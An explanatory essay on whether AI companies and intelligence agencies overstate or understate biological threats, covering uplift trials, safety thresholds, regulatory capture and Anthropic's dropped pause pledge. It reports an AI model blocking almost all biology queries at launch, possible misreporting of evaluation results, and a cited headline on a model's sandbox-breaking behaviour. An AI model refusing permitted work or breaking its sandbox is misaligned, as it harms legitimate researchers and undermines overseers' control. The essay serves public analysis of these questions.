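# Why AI companies and intelligence agencies may overstate or understate biological threats

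## What AI companies and intelligence agencies claim about biological threats

Biorisk is the risk that biological agents, such as viruses, bacteria and toxins, cause serious harm. These agents can come from nature or escape from a laboratory, but the public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) is mainly about people deliberately using AI models to help them make biological weapons. Since 2025, several of the largest AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have warned that their newest models might give such help. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice make such a weapon.

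AI companies keep much of the evidence for these warnings private. Intelligence agencies have long warned of foreign weapons programmes without revealing their sources, leaving the public to decide how much to believe. A company may gain customers or friendlier rules by overstating or playing down the danger, and an agency may shape its claims to protect its budget or satisfy its political superiors. Outsiders can, at least in principle, retest an AI model, but nobody can order a second look at a programme that a foreign state keeps hidden. How much this difference helps depends on what companies and agencies claim and how they reach those claims.

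### What a model can supply

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have absorbed a great deal of published biology. They can collect facts scattered over many papers, explain them to a beginner, draft a plan and suggest why an experiment failed. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that a website cannot help a reader who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. A chatbot can give that help, and may do it well. Bengio and colleagues cite a virology troubleshooting test on which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts.

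Planning matters as much as laboratory science. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin, a chemical weapon, and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim attributes the limited death toll to the cult's failure to work out how to deliver the sarin. Most company tests focus on laboratory work, and researchers understand planning and delivery less well.

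A chatbot cannot supply materials, equipment or hands-on skill. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though "not absolute", and Anthropic argues that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have already lowered it. The role of hands-on skill is more contested. Biologists speak of tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn at the bench and struggle to put into words. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biorisk, told Transformer that some of it may be scattered information that no human can hold in mind without years of experience, but that a model can. A small laboratory trial that Anthropic ran in 2024 did not settle the question. The eight participants did surprisingly well on basic procedures with or without the model, which left little room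 for the model to help.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with the tools they already had. A model can answer many technical questions correctly and still provide little uplift if a search engine would have helped almost as much.

Suppose 100 novices attempt a laboratory task using only the internet and 3 succeed, while 6 of another 100 succeed using the internet and an AI model. The success rate is twice as high with the model but only three percentage points higher, and in groups of this size the difference could easily be due to chance. If 30 and 60 had succeeded instead, the rate would also have doubled, but the gain would have been 30 points. A writer describing the first result could truthfully report the doubling to alarm readers or the three-point increase to reassure them.

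The small figure does not prove safety, because a few percentage points can mean many more capable people across a large population. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, guesses that about 1% of people with a science or engineering bachelor's degree could synthesise a virus in a laboratory today. He then considers a future AI system that raises this share by ten points to 11%, which would increase the number of capable people in that group elevenfold.

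In tests so far, AI has given novices only modest help with laboratory work. According to Transformer, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices biology tasks, some with a model from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. In each group, between 5% and 7% completed the three core tasks. The trial provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

Experts already know more, so their uplift tends to appear as time saved or better work. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model with expert teams. One scenario concerned viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Speed improved much more than feasibility, on which no team's report scored above 3 out of 10.

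Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, while Active Site compared a model with the present-day internet. The same model can offer large uplift over 2021 tools and hardly any over a recent rival chatbot.

### How a company arrives at a public statement

A company begins with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do or help a person do in a dangerous field. Some consist of written questions. In others, experts grade volunteers' plans, or volunteers do laboratory work with harmless substitutes for dangerous agents, because research on real weapons could break the law or help an attacker. Testers also have to bring out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. If they accept the model's refusals or give it poor tools, the score will be too low.

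The company then compares the results with a safety threshold, a level of capability at which it has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the logic as "if-then", meaning that stricter safeguards follow if a model passes a certain level.

- ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's set of stricter safeguards, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, as a precaution and without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.
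- CB-1 is Anthropic's threshold for a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, known chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential.
- CB-2 is Anthropic's threshold for a model that can replace the scarce world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind.
- "High" is OpenAI's threshold for a model that gives novices meaningful help, relative to the tools of 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats.

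The definitions come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The third-party notes *CB Threat Models* match the short name CB-1 to Anthropic's wording. The definitions leave a lot to judgement. One critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that "High" could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Companies also revise the wording. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 once referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and that Anthropic regards the newer text as a clarification. In August, the technology reporter Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was reworking its framework too, although the company was still using "High" at the end of October.

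On 30 October 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. It has the same trained parameters as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that Rosalind answered 78.3% of questions correctly on one test of hazardous knowledge and Astra 63.3%. Since the parameters are identical, the gap reflects a difference in willingness to answer more than a difference in knowledge. OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for ability that safety training may conceal. This adjustment raised Rosalind's score to 85.0%, moving it above the 80% mark that OpenAI treats as indicative of "High". Rosalind's adjusted scores passed the mark on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept it at "High" while warning that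 such tests do not fully measure the capacity to cause harm.

Executives make the final decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the leadership can approve or reject with a board committee overseeing them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's risk assessments. Thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but called such decisions "a function of vibes" and asked what higher number would have changed the outcome.

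When a company releases a model, it publishes a system card that reports on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also issues a broader *Risk Report* (2026) every three to six months. Anthropic and OpenAI both let some outsiders test their models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation METR were among those that tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. OpenAI (2026) has set out how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union, so some of this disclosure is now subject to law as well as company policy.

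Anthropic's policy still allows it to remove material from what it publishes, whether for public safety, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to meet legal obligations. The company promises to mark each removal and, where it can, to give a brief reason. Bengio and colleagues note that developers report biological and chemical results in varying detail and sometimes withhold them entirely. Outside readers usually cannot tell whether a redacted passage contains dangerous instructions or a weak experiment.

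### How an agency arrives at an estimate

An intelligence estimate starts with secretly gathered material, such as intercepted messages, satellite images and informants' reports. Analysts compare this material with public information and write a judgement. They often know little about the informants, because the officers who recruited them guard their identities even from colleagues. In the United States, the most formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate, which the National Intelligence Council coordinates among the agencies. An agency that disagrees can record its dissent.

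Biological programmes are especially hard to judge because vaccine plants and weapons plants can use much of the same equipment. Photographs of a plant are therefore weak evidence of its purpose, and analysts have to infer what its owners intend.

American intelligence analysts are supposed to distinguish probability from confidence. "Likely" means a probability of roughly 55% to 80%. "High", "moderate" or "low" confidence describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. An agency can therefore judge that a state likely has a weapon but have low confidence in that judgement, perhaps because it rests on a single informant.

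Ministers and presidents receive intelligence estimates first. To win public support for a policy, they may release a summary or quote a line in a speech, and in doing so can present a hedged judgement as fact, as happened with the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons. The public cannot inspect the informant's report behind the claim and often cannot read the dissenting views.

### Four claims that people run together

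People use sentences like "This model could help someone make a bioweapon" to make at least four different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

People with access to an AI model can test what it can do. A company that says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability is making a weaker claim than one that says its model has the capability. The weaker claim describes the limits of the company's tests, and it can be true of a model that would be of no use to an attacker.

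The likelihood of an attack depends on people as well as AI models. Righetti multiplies estimates of how many people have the skill, how many of them would try in a given year, how many the authorities would stop, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. He concludes that, without further safeguards, AI systems that coached users in both laboratory work and planning would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group from 0.15% to about 1%. His 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. The experts and forecasters who reviewed his work gave a median estimate of 0.6%. There have been too few biological attacks to narrow the range much. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that fewer than a couple of dozen have ever taken place. Neither AI companies nor governments have all the relevant information, since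 companies know their models but governments, as Anthropic acknowledges, know more about the plans and intentions of potential attackers.

Whether a model's safeguards are sufficient is a separate question from how capable it is. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as refusals, filters and account checks. A very capable model with good safeguards may add less danger than a weaker model with none. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, because anyone can download and alter its trained parameters. Companies can also fail to apply their own safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes an 11-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report, where it also downgraded a verdict it had given in February. The disclosure of the gap gave outsiders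 new information about Anthropic's filters, but not about the model's ability.

Some claims are about events, such as what users have been caught doing. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". If the account is right, it is evidence that somebody tried something worrying, but it does not establish that they got more from Claude than they would have from a textbook, or that an attack was near.

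### Lies, biased judgement and honest error

When one of these claims turns out to be wrong, critics often accuse the speaker of lying. A speaker is lying only if they believe the statement is false and want others to accept it. For example, a company would be lying about uplift if it announced a large effect when a trial it trusted had found none.

Judgement can be biased without any intent to deceive. Staff at an AI company may run several tests, find the alarming one the most interesting, and build the system card around it. Or they may have a launch date to meet and find good reasons to doubt the same result. In both cases, they believe what they write. Intelligence scholars use the term politicization for bending findings to suit a policy, whether through open pressure or subtler signals about which answers superiors welcome. The subtler signals can influence analysts who would refuse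 to lie. Threat inflation, which means presenting a threat as greater or more certain than the evidence supports, can come from deceit or from bias.

An overstatement can also be an honest error, unrelated to anyone's interests. Infobae describes a likely example. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra on biology questions with web search on, while the comparison models had worked without it. OpenAI corrected the published score from 61.6% to 59.2%. The original figure overstated the model's relative ability, but mismatched settings are an ordinary laboratory mistake, and the company announced the correction itself.

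These three can look identical from outside, which is one reason people consider motive. A motive to mislead weakens a warning as evidence of danger but does not make it evidence of safety. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A careful company would issue a warning in 90% of cases where the danger is real and 10% of cases where it is not, so its warning should raise the observer's estimate to about 69%. A company that profits from alarm might warn in 90% of cases where the danger is real and 60% of cases where it is not, so its warning should raise the estimate only to about 27%. If a company would warn regardless of the facts, the estimate should stay at 20%. The estimate should fall below 20% only if the company is more likely to warn when the danger is absent, which is a much less plausible accusation than self-interest. The same reasoning applies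 to reassurance from a company that wants to sell, and to claims from an agency that wants to please a minister.

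## The view that AI companies overstate the danger

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch (2025) in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture happens when a regulated firm shapes the rules to serve itself instead of the public. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He was writing about AI regulation in general, but biological weapons are one of the dangers Anthropic cites when it asks for regulation.

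Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, suspects that talk of a machine that might destroy humanity serves a different purpose, drawing attention away from the environmental damage and exploited labour behind the products. She told the BBC in 2026 that the companies' warnings were "just part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

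In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post published by Cremieux in June 2026, an anonymous biologist accuses Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk while showing little public evidence that it understands biology. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 lists several biology tests, including a multiple-choice virology exam, but the biologist objects that outsiders cannot see the questions, the settings or the model's answers. The biologist therefore examined BioMysteryBench, a set of biology problems that Anthropic does share, and reported finding several errors within an hour. One problem involved identifying the human organ that some data came from, but the genes were from a mouse.

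The biologist admits that some of these criticisms may be mistaken. Even if they are all correct, they are better evidence of carelessness than of exaggeration. An error in an answer key usually causes a correct answer to be marked wrong, which makes a model look weaker than it is.

The biologist also argues that intelligence alone cannot speed up biology much, because researchers still have to run slow experiments on living systems. If so, dangerous abilities should grow gradually and leave governments time to respond. This is a reasonable objection to fears about entirely new weapons, which Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers. It is less persuasive about known agents, which CB-1 covers, because someone copying earlier work has less to discover.

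The post's title refers to a further worry, that the warnings will harm legitimate research. Anthropic has conceded part of this. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it acknowledged that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so that a weaker model answered even everyday health questions. In August it reduced these diversions by about 85%, but kept them for virology, toxicology and molecular design. It accepted that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their research. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a later biology access programme that Anthropic developed with the US government.

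Governments may also believe a company's claims about danger. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on AI policy on 11 June 2026. The next day, the US Department of Commerce required the company to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, though the timing alone does not show that the essay prompted the order. The biologist thinks Anthropic's claims about hacking were partly responsible, and fears that claims about biology could have the same effect.

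### Laws that cost rivals more

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes the idea on which Sacks's charge depends. A firm can drive competitors out of a market by raising their costs, which can be cheaper than the older tactic of selling at a loss until they give up. Regulation is one way to do this to smaller competitors, because part of the cost of obeying a law is fixed. A developer needs testers, lawyers and written reports however many customers it has.

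Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $10 million a year. A large firm with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue on compliance. A small firm with revenue of $50 million and a profit of $5 million spends 20%, loses money and closes. If the large firm picks up half of the small firm's sales and keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it gains $10 million, which covers what the law cost it. If ten such firms close, it gains $100 million and is better off with the law than without it, even if the law makes nobody safer.

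A law like this is easier to pass if it has a respectable purpose. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, by the economist Bruce Yandle, explained this pattern in 1983 using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, also support them because they close legal competitors for a day. When Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, he was surprised to meet industry representatives who feared he would succeed in removing costly rules.

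Anthropic's critics compare the company to both the Baptists and the bootleggers who supported bans on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers for profit. The comparison helps explain why a company might welcome regulation, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real, because bootleggers would profit from the bans whether or not the Baptists were right about alcohol.

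### Whom Anthropic's proposals would cover

Anthropic's main reply to Sacks is that the laws it supports exempt small firms. The dispute seems to have started with SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said he would have preferred a single federal standard.

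A week after Sacks's post, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei also argued that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them work with it. The exemption is the stronger argument, because a company could want more customers that build products on Claude and still want fewer start-ups that train their own models and may compete with it.

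In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a fuller proposal, its *Advanced AI Framework*. It would cover only developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Covered developers would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including biological weapons, and publish a risk report at least every six months. They would also have to let an independent evaluator examine the models and publish a review. One option in the framework would let a government agency fine a developer, or stop it from releasing more models, if the agency found certain violations.

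The table shows how the imaginary $10 million law would apply with a $500 million revenue exemption if none of the three firms qualified through its research spending.

| Firm | Yearly revenue | Cost without the exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $10 billion | 0.1% of revenue | 0.1% of revenue |
| Medium | $600 million | 1.7% of revenue | 1.7% of revenue |
| Small | $50 million | 20% of revenue | nothing |

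With the exemption, the small firm stays in business, and the large firm pays $10 million without gaining the small firm's customers. A company trying to keep out small rivals would have little reason to ask for the exemption.

Many critics worry about the effect of regulation on smaller AI companies. Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only wealthy companies could afford independent testing, and that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complex compliance rules. Anthropic's framework would exempt that start-up unless it trained a very large model and passed one of the two financial thresholds.

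A narrower version of the argument still holds. The medium firm in the table pays about 17 times as large a share of its revenue as the large one. A young company with few sales but more than $1 billion in yearly research spending could also be covered, and it may be a greater threat to Anthropic than a tiny start-up is. The thresholds could also change. Anthropic suggests that, as training becomes cheaper, governments may need a threshold based on what models can do. This would make sense for safety, since a small company can build a dangerous model, but it could burden the small companies that are now exempt.

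Sacks renewed his attack in August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that Sacks compared an AI regulator to the offices that issue American driving licences and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. This objection differs from the charge of regulatory capture, because Anthropic's own models would also be in the queue and a delay could cost the company a lot. Kahn responds that large restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public benefits from the rules.

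### Open-weight models

Exempting small firms does not help a large developer of open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps it on its own computers and can tighten its safeguards later, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it or monitor users who remove its safeguards.

Under Anthropic's framework, the agency could act on a finding that a developer's models pose a significant catastrophic risk "even taking active safeguards into account". If a closed model and an open-weight model had the same dangerous knowledge of biology, the closed one might pass because its filters work well. The open-weight one would get little credit for filters that users can delete, so its developer might have to remove some of the knowledge from the model or keep the parameters private. In extreme cases the agency could also require limits on a model already in use, but these are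 nearly impossible to impose once thousands of people have copies.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it could gain from this difference whatever its intentions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. They were reacting to talk of restrictions that followed the release of Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model. Anthropic did not sign, and critics including Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business.

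Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo the same safety tests before release.

The same tests can still affect developers of open-weight and closed models very differently. Whether that is unfair depends on how dangerous the models are. A stricter result for open-weight models is justified if a model could seriously help an attacker, because safeguards that can be removed offer less protection, but if the danger is slight, the rule mainly benefits companies that sell closed models. Critics who cite the rule's effect on competition as evidence that the danger is exaggerated are therefore assuming part of what they need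 to prove.

The critics have interests of their own. Sacks comes from venture capital, an industry that profits when start-ups grow quickly. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the open-weight letter, sells the chips that run both open and closed models. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, endorsed Sacks, while Anthropic's defender Reid Hoffman is a partner at a firm that has invested in the company. Mechanize, which makes training environments for AI companies, sponsored the biologist's post. The biologist quotes two Mechanize essays to support the argument and is anonymous, so readers cannot check for other connections.

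Yandle's pattern can also apply to opponents of regulation. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of his theory by another regulatory economist, finds that the pattern is universal, although the moral arguments that succeed vary between administrations. In the AI debate, protecting start-ups and staying ahead of China are respectable reasons to oppose new rules, and some people who give these reasons would also make money if the rules failed. As with Anthropic, their interests don't prove that they are wrong.

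### Danger as advertising

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also tells people that the model is very capable. Most customers and journalists cannot judge a model's results on a virology test, but they can understand a company's warning about its own product. The warning may impress people who will never use the model for biology, such as programmers choosing a coding tool.

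OpenAI faced this accusation in 2019 over GPT-2, an early language model that could continue a piece of text in a similar style. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would release only a much smaller version because it feared "malicious applications of the technology", such as misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. The company also used the announcement to promote the model's record scores on language tests and the "unprecedented quality" of its writing samples.

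The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model while keeping it from academic researchers. One resulting headline read "Brace for the robot apocalypse", though OpenAI had published only a brief list of risks without a rigorous assessment. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes a flurry of articles about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". OpenAI had been more cautious, writing that it was not sure withholding the model was the right decision and that other researchers could reproduce it.

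GPT-2 was still a real advance. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalls searching his own model's output in 2016 for a single plausible sentence. GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns shocked him. OpenAI could therefore have been right about the model's ability but wrong about how much harm it would do.

The company released a larger version in May 2019 and the full model about nine months after the first announcement. By then, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. In a Cornell University survey, however, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly more than the 6.72 they gave the next largest version. That small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

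Critics can point out that OpenAI received months of attention for a danger that did not visibly appear. But the full model was not public during those months, so the lack of misuse is weak evidence that the worry was foolish. According to OpenAI's timeline, the AI company Hugging Face and a group from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute also held back large models, so OpenAI was not alone in its worry, although these groups could also have enjoyed the attention.

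Amodei and Clark co-wrote the 2019 announcement before they helped found Anthropic. Anthropic's recent statements combine promise and danger in a similar way. In its August post on Fable 5, the company says the model can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, which would both interest drug companies and worry security officials.

Blocking almost all biology questions, however, would have been an odd way for Anthropic to impress drug companies. The company gave up some use of its product, and an act that costs money can be better evidence of sincerity than a warning alone. It is unclear how much Anthropic gave up. Kahn attributes part of the company's rapid growth to demand for its coding tools, so losing most biology users for a few weeks may not have cost it much.

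### Raising money

Claims of danger may also attract investors. If they believe a technology could threaten the world, they may conclude that whoever controls it will become extremely rich. Bender makes the fundraising argument bluntly in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), saying that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". Her remark is about the term "AI", not warnings about weapons, and she offers no figures there.

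Anthropic has attracted a lot of money while issuing warnings. Amodei wrote in October 2025 that its revenue had grown from a yearly rate of $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. By August 2026, according to a Bloomberg story that Kahn summarises, the rate had reached $65 billion, and investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. But growth on this scale would attract investors to almost any business, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the valuation, if any, came from fear.

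Better evidence would be an investor's memo that cited the warnings as a reason to invest, or a comparison of funding between similar companies that did and did not issue them. Neither Sacks nor Bender offers such evidence in the remarks quoted here. Warnings could plausibly attract investment, but the case for this is much weaker than the case that regulation can favour large firms.

Some critics think the warnings are bad for business. On the podcast where Sacks repeated his charge in August, the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei had turned the public against AI. Baker linked this hostility to local opposition to data centres and said it was creating difficulties for AI companies. He and Sacks could both be right if Anthropic gained while the rest of the industry suffered. But Anthropic needs data centres too, and the June order cut off its foreign customers. The company is also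 preparing to go public, which would give it legal reasons to be careful about what it tells investors.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

A company that warns about its model has the same opportunities to gain from regulation, publicity and investment whether its warnings are honest or exaggerated. To show that it has overstated the danger, critics need to compare its public claims with the evidence it had when it made them.

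Anthropic wrote in its August post that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", which it explained as capabilities that the person "could not find anywhere else". This is a much stronger claim than saying that the company cannot rule out a danger. The post does not say how large the uplift was. If the tests compared Fable 5 only with internet searches, or found only that people worked faster, they would not support the claim. The claim would be false if a rival model gave the same help.

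The wording matters because a model can save experts time without giving them a workable new capability, as Anthropic's later tests of Mythos 5.2 suggest. But those tests used a different model, so they cannot show that the statement about Fable 5 was wrong.

Predictions are harder to check. In his July post on open-weight models, Amodei worried that sufficiently capable AI might "quickly weaponize pandemic-level viruses with widely available materials". This goes well beyond the modest help that novices received in the Active Site trial, and OpenAI still says that access to laboratories and sensitive materials is a barrier. However, Amodei was describing a possible future model, and he wrote that testing should settle the question. Critics can fairly ask for his reasons, but he did not say that Claude can already do this, so it would be unfair to accuse him of exaggerating present evidence.

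A company can also overstate a danger by publishing an alarming result and leaving out a reassuring one. To detect this, outsiders would need to see the omitted test, or internal messages in which staff doubted the claim before the company made it. Anthropic's framework would give independent evaluators the unredacted risk reports and allow them to publish disagreements. It would also prohibit materially misleading statements in required disclosures, but that rule probably wouldn't cover an executive's essay or podcast interview.

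Outsiders can look for exaggeration without access to company files by testing the model themselves. If they try as hard as the company did to bring out the model's best performance and still find far less ability than the company reported, they have good evidence that the company overstated the danger.

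## The view that AI companies play the danger down

Outside testers could also find that a model can do more than its maker reported. Critics who expect this point out that AI companies make money by releasing models. A finding of danger delays a release or makes the product worse for some customers, so people who want the launch have a reason to look for flaws in the finding. Researchers quoted in CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures to limit risk of users* complained in May 2025 that companies were putting profit ahead of research and skipping rigorous tests.

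This view and the charge of exaggeration can both be true, because a company could exaggerate what future models might do while understating what the model it now sells can do.

### What a finding of danger costs

If tests show, two weeks before a planned launch, that a new model has crossed a safety threshold for biology, the company has to extend its safeguards before releasing it. Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers, separate programs that read users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Engineers need time to train the classifiers and attack them to find weaknesses. Once the model is on sale, the classifiers use computing power and block some harmless questions, which annoys customers such as Benchling, a laboratory software firm that, according to Anthropic, uses Claude to help researchers organise their data.

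Rivals keep launching models while a company delays a release. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. If a four-week delay sent 5% of that spending to competitors, Anthropic would lose roughly $250 million. Customers do compare models, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI that quarter partly because people disliked several of Anthropic's.

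A company that misses a real danger may lose nothing, because an attack may never happen. If one does happen, most of the damage falls on other people. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). If the model of a company worth $1 trillion helped to start an epidemic that did $10 trillion of damage, shareholders would bear only a tenth of the loss, even if the courts took everything the company had.

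The company therefore promptly bears the full loss from a false alarm (a warning of a threat that was not there), but it bears only part of the harm from a miss (a real threat that it did not warn of).

The same pressure can also speed up safety work. While Anthropic was preparing its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained the company's early start by saying "We really don't want to impact customers", according to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic argues that a rule against releasing a dangerous model without safeguards gives it a commercial reason to have them ready. This incentive works only if the company follows the rule, and TIME pointed out that Anthropic judged its own compliance and faced no penalty for a breach except damage to its reputation.

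### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic said its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

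On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the promise. The main reason it gave was the argument from deployment pressure, which Anthropic itself faces. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if one careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

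Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in an accompanying post. Government action on AI safety had been slow, and politicians now cared more about competitiveness. One company might be unable to build some of the protections that the old policy planned for later models. The evidence was also less clear than Anthropic had expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in.

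Anthropic will still delay a very capable model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, though it will then delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. The other is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk but has not yet matched them. Neither condition applies in a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to launch is greatest.

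For known biological weapons, the company promised to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 whatever its competitors do. For new weapons, it plans to extend the same level of protection to more uses, but it recommends that the whole industry meet a higher standard that would stop even well-funded teams of attackers. It says it cannot commit to that standard unilaterally. A company trying to hide a danger would be unlikely to publish the gap between its own plans and what it considers adequate.

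Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on the old promise. One commenter on the forum LessWrong wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to account. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

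One of those changes came in May 2025, about a week before Anthropic launched Opus 4 and had to meet its ASL-3 security standard for the first time. The company excluded sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves the standard had to stop. It reasoned that large-scale biological misuse was more likely to come from many users getting past the filters than from an employee stealing the model. That is plausible if the thief keeps the model, but much less so if the thief publishes it for anyone to download.

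Other companies had also made their safety commitments conditional. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change, remained more protective than the rival and did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote that it might not adopt its own safety measures unless others adopted similar ones.

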